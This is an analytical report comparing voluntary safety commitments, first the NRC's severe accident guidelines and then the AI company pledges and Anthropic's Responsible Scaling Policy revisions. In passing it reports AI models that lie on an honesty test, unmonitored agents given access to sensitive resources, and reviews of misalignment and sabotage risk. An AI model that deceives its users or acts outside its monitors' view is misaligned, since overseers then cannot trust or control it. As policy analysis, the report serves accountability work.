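In 2012 the NRC ordered plants to prepare for losing all normal electrical power for an indefinite time and to install better gauges for the pools that hold spent fuel. In 2015 its staff proposed a rule that would make these orders permanent and turn the severe accident guidelines into a legal requirement. They argued that a requirement would keep the guidelines effective over time, and said the voluntary approach had not been entirely successful.

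Most of the rule's added cost came from the guidelines, because the orders already covered nearly everything else. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Analysis* (2015) estimated the industry's cost at $30 million up front and $2.4 million a year, or $58 million in present value at a 7% discount rate. The average site's share was about $510,000 up front and $42,000 a year. Complying with the 2012 orders and related initiatives had cost the average site about $29 million up front.

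The benefits were much harder to estimate. The staff had no risk model for measuring the guidelines' effect, so they used results from a separate study of containment designs, which showed only a small safety benefit. But that study covered two types of boiling-water reactor and left out some kinds of accident. The NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety agreed that the study could not support broad conclusions about the fleet.

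The staff therefore based their case on "defence in depth", the principle of having several layers of protection in case one fails. They argued that the guidelines support two of those layers, the containment building and emergency planning for the public. This is a good reason to have guidelines, but it doesn't show how much protection a legal requirement adds when plants already have them.

The rule would have to prevent a major release of radiation only rarely to justify its cost, which the staff estimated at $4.2 million a year at the 7% discount rate. If such a release would do $100 billion of harm, a figure chosen only for illustration, preventing one about every 24,000 years would cover that cost. No operating record could show whether the rule would do that, so the decision depended on judgment about how effective the guidelines were and how well plants would maintain them without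 a rule.

### The 2015 vote

On 27 August 2015 the NRC announced that its commissioners had removed the requirement from the proposed rule. Chairman Burns and Commissioners Svinicki and Ostendorff had voted against the requirement, and Baran had voted for it.

Burns accepted that some plants had neglected the guidelines, but wrote that they had since fixed the problems and that the industry had updated its guidance after Fukushima. He was right that the 2011 results were out of date, but he cited no new inspection of all plants. The plants had also improved only after a disaster, an inspection and a proposal to regulate, so their conduct in those four years was weak evidence of what they would do once attention faded.

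Ostendorff argued that the guidelines were not necessary for adequate protection, so the NRC's policy allowed a voluntary approach. He also objected that the staff had let general arguments override the available numbers. Svinicki feared that an unmeasured benefit like defence in depth could justify any safety requirement. Her concern is reasonable, but the available numbers were a poor basis for concluding that the benefit was small, because they came from a study that was never meant to measure the guidelines.

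Given the 2011 inspections, Baran thought the NRC could not be confident that every plant would maintain its guidelines voluntarily. He also found it inconsistent to require emergency equipment as a matter of adequate protection but not the guidelines for using it after core damage. This is a fair point about the later stages of an accident, but the equipment is mainly meant to prevent core damage, and plants have separate instructions for that.

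Baran's argument about cost is less convincing. The industry's Nuclear Energy Institute had told the commissioners that a requirement would not make plants do more than they already were, and Baran concluded that the rule would bring a substantial safety benefit at little or no cost. But this counts the voluntary work as already happening when estimating costs and ignores it when estimating benefits. If plants were already doing everything the rule required, its only benefit would be to stop them from dropping the work later, and it would then impose the cost of continuing it.

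The majority's position has a similar problem in reverse. If plants had fixed their lapses, as Burns believed, a rule would bring little benefit, but it would also cost much less than $58 million. Either way, the answer depended on how long plants would keep following the guidelines during the 63 years the analysis covered, and no commissioner estimated this.

In *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans* (2015), Edwin Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, accused the NRC of letting the industry regulate itself. The group said the decision would deny the agency the authority to review the plans or issue citations for poor ones. It was largely right about citations, because the NRC cannot directly enforce a voluntary commitment, but it was too pessimistic about reviews, since Burns, Ostendorff and Baran all wanted regular inspections.

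### Written commitments and the 2019 rule

Before the vote, the Nuclear Energy Institute had offered a stronger promise. It supported a formal written commitment from each site to maintain the guidelines, keep them consistent with changes to the plant, integrate them with other emergency procedures and promptly adopt industry revisions. This addressed the problem of outdated documents at plants such as Byron. As the commissioners described it, the offer did not include drills, so a plant could meet the commitment without practising the guidelines.

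Ostendorff said that if a plant broke a formal commitment, the NRC could issue a notice of deviation and record any related finding in its oversight programme. Baran wanted inspectors to check the guidelines at least every three years. Regular checks would be more useful to an analyst than the written commitment alone, since plants had also made written commitments in 1995.

The commissioners approved the final rule by three votes to two on 24 January 2019 and gave plants two years to comply, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. The rule left the severe accident guidelines voluntary, but the dispute had shifted to flooding. Burns, now in the minority with Baran, objected that the majority had dropped a requirement to plan for the flood risks that plants had recently reassessed. He thought this would "significantly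 weaken" the NRC's response to Fukushima, according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. The majority replied that work on those risks would continue site by site.

When Burns explained in 2015 why the guidelines could stay voluntary, he pointed to plants' improved defences against external events such as floods. By his account, the 2019 rule weakened those defences, which makes the guidelines more important and a lapse in maintaining them more serious.

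An analyst estimating how much credit to give the guidelines today would need recent inspection results and would have to check that the NRC still collects them, because the oversight programme can change even if the industry's promise stays the same. In January 2026 Safford recorded the commissioners' approval of several revisions to the programme. Under one of them, some problems that plants identify themselves will no longer count when the NRC decides how closely to supervise those plants.

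## The 2023 and 2024 AI safety pledges and how well they were kept

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty AI companies promised governments that they would each publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how the company will test for catastrophic risks and what safeguards it will apply. Some had already made looser promises to the White House in 2023. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline for the Seoul promise, twelve had published a framework. Publishing is only the first part of that promise, and a company may not follow its framework. Similarly, every US nuclear plant had accident guidelines, but many left them out of drills.

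### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the eight promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to red-team their models, which means having insiders and outsiders try to make the models do harm. They also agreed to share information about risks, protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward people who report flaws, and label AI-made audio and images. The remaining promises were to publish a report on each major new model, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

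The promises took effect immediately and were to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House set no later deadlines and assigned nobody to check compliance. The most specific promise was that the reports would include safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. But it applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company releasing the world's second-best model didn't have to report on it. For the companies that signed in September, the promise instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

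### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They included xAI, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), none of which had signed the White House promises. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that tests AI models.

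In its framework, each company has to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and say what it will do if a model reaches one. It can continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This goes much further than anything in the White House text, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. The signatories also said that their approaches might evolve and that they would publish their reasons for any change, so a company can weaken its framework without necessarily breaking the pledge. This flexibility probably does not extend to abandoning the commitment not to deploy, since that would change the promise itself and not just how the company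 meets it.

The table compares both pledges with the 2016 automatic braking commitment.

| | Braking, 2016 | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 20, with over 99% of US sales | 16 | 20 |
| Measurable test | Minimum speed reduction in set tests | None | Thresholds that each company sets |
| Date | 95% of vehicles by a set production year | Immediate, with no later milestones | Framework due by February 2025, no other dates |
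| Tracking | Yearly figures for each carmaker | None | Each company reports on itself, with exceptions for risk and trade secrets |

The deadline for publishing a framework is the only part of either AI pledge that outsiders can check as easily as the carmakers' progress. Coverage is also harder to measure for the AI pledges, because catastrophic risk has no equivalent of market share. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, graded nine leading developers in 2026. Seven of them had signed the Seoul commitments, but only four had signed the White House ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had signed neither.

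### Scores on the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, gathered up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers scored each answer independently, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

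The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each had 67%, and Apple came last with 13%.

These six top scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for companies that build the most capable models. They averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. An analyst estimating the effect of a rule on frontier developers should start from the Forum's average, because companies such as Adobe and Salesforce account for little of the risk. The table gives the averages by promise, with the Forum's calculated from its members' individual scores.

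| Promise | All 16 companies | Six Forum members |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 81% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% |
| Sharing information | 53% | 83% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | 75% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | 44% |

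The study gives two different average scores for protecting model weights because it lists Palantir's score as 0% in one place and 100% in another.

The best result, for labelling, is partly an artefact, because half of the companies did not make models that produce audio or images and Wang and colleagues gave most of them full marks. The overall average also weights all questions equally, though some matter much more than others for catastrophic risk. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk in the promise, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the US government's AI safety institute. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five, all Forum members, reported safety evaluations.

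Some companies judged their own compliance more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta counted its public releases as information sharing, while the researchers required companies to share something beyond what they had published. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws but did not say they covered its AI systems. In other cases the researchers were lenient, giving companies credit for a positive step even when other conduct worked against it.

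Wang and colleagues also wanted companies to clarify whether the pledge had changed what they did. For a no-rule baseline, this matters mainly because it helps show whether a practice will last. A company that protects its model weights to keep competitors from stealing them has a reason to continue after the White House loses interest.

### Who published a framework

Nine days after the Paris summit began, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the original 16 companies had missed the Seoul deadline for at least one part of the pledge. A company could miss a part by having no framework at all or by leaving something out of a published one, so this finding does not show how far each company fell short.

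By December 2025 twelve companies had frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as failing to honour the commitment. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* distinguishes two of those eight: IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six had published nothing that METR counted.

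Twelve of the 20 companies (60%) published a document, but using that share as the pledge's credit in the baseline would be a mistake. It gives Inflection the same weight as OpenAI and doesn't measure how much protection each document promises.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practice from every framework would reach 54%. These scores reflect how much protection the companies promised in writing, not whether they kept those promises.

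Adherence to the pledges can be hard to measure. The Seoul text states that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold, but Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. They also found that companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, so a company could keep its word without ever pausing.

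### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is broader and more recent. The Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers from five of the nine companies. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in six areas. Each graded only the areas they specialized in and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The table shows the overall grades, the grades for safety frameworks and the Institute's account of how each company stood on the Seoul pledge.

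| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Seoul pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Published, substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Published, implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Published, implementation in progress |
| Meta | D+ | C− | Published, substantially implemented |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | Signed, no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | Not signed |
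| xAI | F | D | Published, implementation in progress |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not signed |
| Mistral | F | F | Signed, no framework |

The grades measure how good a company's safety practices are, not whether it kept its promises. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were graded even though they had not signed the pledges, and a company could keep a modest promise in full and still get a poor grade. Anthropic's score of 2.66 out of 4.3 therefore doesn't mean that it kept 62% of its commitments.

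The last column comes closer to measuring adherence, but it relies heavily on what companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (November 2025) listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented" and the extent of Meta's implementation as unclear. By July 2026, Meta had moved up to "substantially implemented" and xAI had dropped to "in progress". Meta had answered the 2026 survey, but xAI, for the first time, had not. Some of the change may therefore reflect which companies answered rather than what they did.

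The Institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios led with this finding in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Because the companies changed the pledges themselves, this is mainly evidence about whether pledges last, rather than whether companies follow them while they are in place.

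### Late and missing documents

The clearest lapses concern documents that companies had promised to publish. xAI met the Seoul deadline of February 2025 only with a draft that was largely placeholders. It gave itself until 10 May to finish and missed that date too, according to The Midas Project, as reported in Çelebi (2025), *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. It published a fuller version in August.

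A six-month delay is short in an analysis covering ten years, but AI companies release major models several times a year. In July, before finishing its framework, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI had not signed the White House promise to publish such reports, but the Seoul text includes a similar one.

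Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it the company's most capable model. On 9 April the model still had no safety report, also called a model card, according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Google said that it had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". It did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had promised at Seoul to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing risk.

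Google published documentation later, and the White House text sets no date for a report, so its defenders could call this a delay rather than a breach. But a report published weeks after release cannot help users or outside experts judge the model before people start relying on it. OpenAI also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and critics complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail.

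### Disputes over what companies did

More recent disputes concern whether companies followed their own frameworks. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several cases from The Midas Project's tracking. In the earliest, from August 2025, xAI's new framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. If xAI can decide which models its limit covers after seeing their scores, an analyst can't rely on the limit.

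In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Its framework appeared to require models with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was clear.

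An analyst should lower the promise's estimated protection whether OpenAI broke the promise, as critics say, or the promise covered less than readers had thought, as OpenAI's reading implies. That reading also weakens the safeguard in practice. OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for long-range autonomy, so it may not know when the requirement applies.

The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for harder problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires a new evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led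 Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

That suspicion is plausible but unproven. Even on Google's account, a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase. If Google did the extra evaluations before launch, it may have kept its promise to test without giving the public a way to confirm it.

These cases show that lapses happen at leading companies, but not how often, because a watchdog looks for broken promises and has little reason to record releases that went as planned. The list is also biased against companies that make specific promises. Anyone could compare xAI's 71.9% with its 50% limit, but a company that had promised only "acceptable" honesty could have released the same model without an obvious breach.

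### What public documents can prove

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no public proof, but they acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence. If the published documents are accurate, an average score of 53% is therefore consistent with true adherence anywhere from 53% to 100%. If some documents exaggerate, true adherence could be below 53%.

The analyst can narrow this range by asking whether a company that kept the promise would have published proof. If the company promised to publish something and no publication can be found, that counts as a failure, provided the promise covered the model in question. Promises to reward people for reporting flaws are nearly as easy to judge, because the rewards work only if people know about them. Promises about security measures are much harder to judge, because describing the measures in detail can help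 thieves.

Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 70% chance that a company has a reward scheme, and the same chance that it has a programme to catch employees stealing weights. If a company with a reward scheme would document it 90% of the time, finding no proof lowers the chance that the scheme exists to 19%. If a company with a programme against theft would document it only 30% of the time, finding no proof lowers the chance that the programme exists only to 62%. The low scores for protecting weights are therefore weak evidence that companies left them unprotected, while the low scores for reward schemes are more worrying.

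Openness can also make a company look worse. The Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI because external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal use, so others may have done the same or worse. If analysts reduced credit for admitted faults but not for silence, companies would have a reason to disclose less.

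Publishing a policy does not prove that a company follows it. The Institute cannot independently verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true. When xAI (2025) updated its framework that December, it wrote that the document complied with California's new law on frontier AI, but this does not show whether xAI will apply the document's limits to its next model. As with the nuclear guidelines, writing the policy is largely a one-time expense, while following it can cost money or delay a product at every release.

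Outside reviewers with access to a company's records could test this directly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests translating a framework's commitments into specific checks, as auditors already do in finance. For example, a promise to keep weights secure could become a list of who may access them and a log of who did. Reviewers would then need to do less interpretation of vague wording. But the company or a firm it hires would identify the checks, so a reviewer could find full compliance with checks that offer little protection.

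## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its revisions

Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute both gave Anthropic's safety framework the highest marks, but Anthropic has revised the text eight times since September 2023. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards were not ready. That promise does not appear to have ever required Anthropic to pause, so dropping it weakened the policy rather than violating it.

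### The original if-then promises

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research centre GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic made a series of if-then promises. If a model could do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what much more capable models would need.

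Anthropic had to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. This wider exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

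If-then promises require little of a company until a model reaches the threshold, so years of compliance may not show whether it will keep them. One of Anthropic's did come due, and in May 2025 the company activated ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. This is good evidence that the policy could produce real safeguards. But in its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes their cost as reasonable, so the activation doesn't show what the company would have done if keeping its promise had meant stopping work.

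### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and appears to be the latest version, includes a changelog of the policy's revisions. The table classifies the main changes by whether they require less of Anthropic, require more of it or only clarify the text.

| Version | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Weakening |
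| 2.0 | Wider exception for competitors' behaviour | Weakening |
| 2.0 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Strengthening |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Strengthening |
| 2.1 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Weakening |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Fewer insider threats to guard against | Weakening |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause, and stronger security becomes a recommendation | Weakening |
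| 3.0 | Regular risk reports and a public roadmap | Strengthening |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Explains a threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2, April 2026 | An outside trust can request external reviews | Strengthening |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer employees see the full risk report | Weakening |
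| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something | Strengthening |

Counting the rows in each category would be misleading, because the loss of the pause promise matters more than most of the others combined.

### Lapses and the changes that followed them

When Anthropic issued version 2.0, it also reviewed how well it had followed the first version. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses:

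- It finished a round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some tests of models' autonomy without updating the policy, which the old text arguably required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do.
- The tests in one area were not designed to show that models were a safe distance below the threshold.

These are cases of non-adherence. Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk, which is plausible, although nobody outside the company appears to have checked.

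Anthropic responded to three of the four partly by changing the policy's text. After missing a three-month deadline by three days, it extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. That is a fair reason, but the conduct that broke the first version would have complied with the second. An analyst who looked only at adherence would see an improvement, even though part of the change was in the standard.

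Version 2.2, the last revision before version 3.0, came on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to guard against. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

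Anthropic argued that the weapons risk at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen because someone gets around the safeguards than because an employee steals the model. This is a reasonable argument about the risk, but it doesn't explain the timing. If Anthropic's security could not yet stop such insiders, the old text would have forced it to delay the release or break its promise. It is not public whether this was the case, but an analyst should still lower the estimate of persistence somewhat when a company relaxes a requirement days before it applies.

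### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference is clearest for models that could help experts create new biological weapons. For these, Anthropic promised protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter and would probably require SL4, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe SL4 as protection against theft by state-level attackers. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to achieve SL4 itself.

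Anthropic also removed a threshold after it became hard to show that a model had not crossed it. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that such determinations were becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, at which a model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

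**The appendix on competitors.** Some promises to delay survive in an appendix, but they depend on what other companies do:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the new AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it loses its lead.
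- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay as needed to match their safeguards.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay in a close race against even one careless competitor. Without a rule, an analyst should consider that situation quite likely, since nothing would compel every company to be careful. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made some safeguards depend on what competitors do.

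Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old promise was also conditional, but it started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them. The new promise starts from weaker safeguards and has Anthropic raise them if the conditions are right. The starting point matters most when Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are. In that case, the old text favoured keeping the safeguards, while the new text favours going ahead.

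**Risk reports and external review.** Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must approve the report if its case depends heavily on competitors' models being just as dangerous. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, and Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply.

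Anthropic must also either keep its safeguards in line with what it describes in a report or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It could therefore let a safeguard lapse, disclose the lapse in the next report and still comply. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights several incidents that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including one in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. Analysts can use such disclosures, and should count a lapse as lost protection even if it did not break the policy.

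Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but it calls them public goals, not "hard commitments". By April it had met two of them by starting research projects on unusually strong security and completing an internal report on data retention. An analyst can count completed work like this without relying on Anthropic's promises.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because the danger depends on what every company does. If it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also found that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so its warnings were unlikely to persuade others. Governments had done less than it had hoped, and some of the safeguards it might need later were beyond any single company.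 RAND describes its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund report another reason, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. If-then promises have this flaw when the company does its own testing. Removing the consequence makes it easier for the company to answer honestly, but also makes the answer less useful. Outside testing could have addressed the incentive while leaving the if-then promise in place.

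Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding and then treated it as optional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described the old commitments to pause as "implied". Version 2.2 supports the critics because it contains an explicit public commitment not to train or deploy. The exception to that commitment favors Anthropic's interpretation, but less so for the first year, when it covered only extreme emergencies.

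On the evidence so far, Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to act on it. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so withdrawing the promise did not breach the RSP itself. The critics have a stronger case under the Seoul pledge, in which Anthropic agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its own threshold. Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that pledge because it allows Anthropic to go ahead despite a high absolute risk if it thinks the benefits justify doing so.

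Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also wanted more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals. But they valued the new reports and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. On balance, they thought it better for the company to be honest about what it would do than to make a promise it wouldn't keep.

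A company's honesty about its plans makes a baseline more accurate but doesn't make anyone safer. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and an analyst who agreed would have given the promise little credit. Suppose a pause would have prevented $10 billion of harm and the analyst saw a 20% chance that Anthropic would go through with it. The old baseline would include $2 billion of prevented harm, so losing the promise removes $2 billion, not $10 billion.

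The episode should also affect how analysts treat other companies' promises. Anthropic had the best-rated framework, but its promise to pause lasted 29 months, about a quarter of the ten years that a typical analysis covers. Its reasons for dropping the promise apply to every competing developer.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic described version 3.1 as mostly clarification. It explained that the new AI research threshold meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic says it always intended this meaning, but it makes the threshold harder to reach, because researchers who are twice as productive do not necessarily make progress twice as fast. The change therefore weakened the policy for anyone who had read the threshold the other way. Anthropic also stated that it could still pause when the policy didn't require it, which adds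 no obligation.

Under version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an external review and must approve the reviewers. This partly makes up for the narrow conditions for review in version 3.0, since someone other than Anthropic's managers can start one.

The new weapons threshold in version 3.3 is harder to classify. Version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help expert teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic now counts damage comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must also be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which makes the threshold harder to reach. It is not obvious which definition a model would meet first.

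In version 3.4, Anthropic narrowed the AI research threshold in one way, to fit its aim of capturing runaway acceleration. The threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic also reduced the guaranteed readership of unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. This weakens a check, because the company relies partly on employees to object if the public version hides too much, although 200 readers are still a lot.

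### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to count expected doublings as well as observed ones. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the AI research threshold on the basis of expected future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

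In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Version 2.2 would have required safeguards stronger than ASL-3 if AI research accelerated dramatically, and a pause if those safeguards were not ready. Anthropic might therefore have had to act on this promise within about nine months of removing it, unless the company had used the exception for competitors. Under version 3.4, it is unclear whether the announcement even makes external review compulsory, because that duty depends on a particular model crossing the threshold.

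On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It is not clear that the RSP required the pause. The pause counts against the view that Anthropic would never give up revenue for safety, and an analyst could reasonably give it weight in a forecast of the next few months.

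It is weaker evidence about later years. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and a pause in releases doesn't stop it from developing stronger models for its own use. Anthropic's chief executive calls pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), though he wants the industry to slow down and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The same essay proposes legislation and presents the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of its principles. As with automatic braking, some of this conduct may depend on the prospect of a law.

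### METR's review and what low risk shows

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

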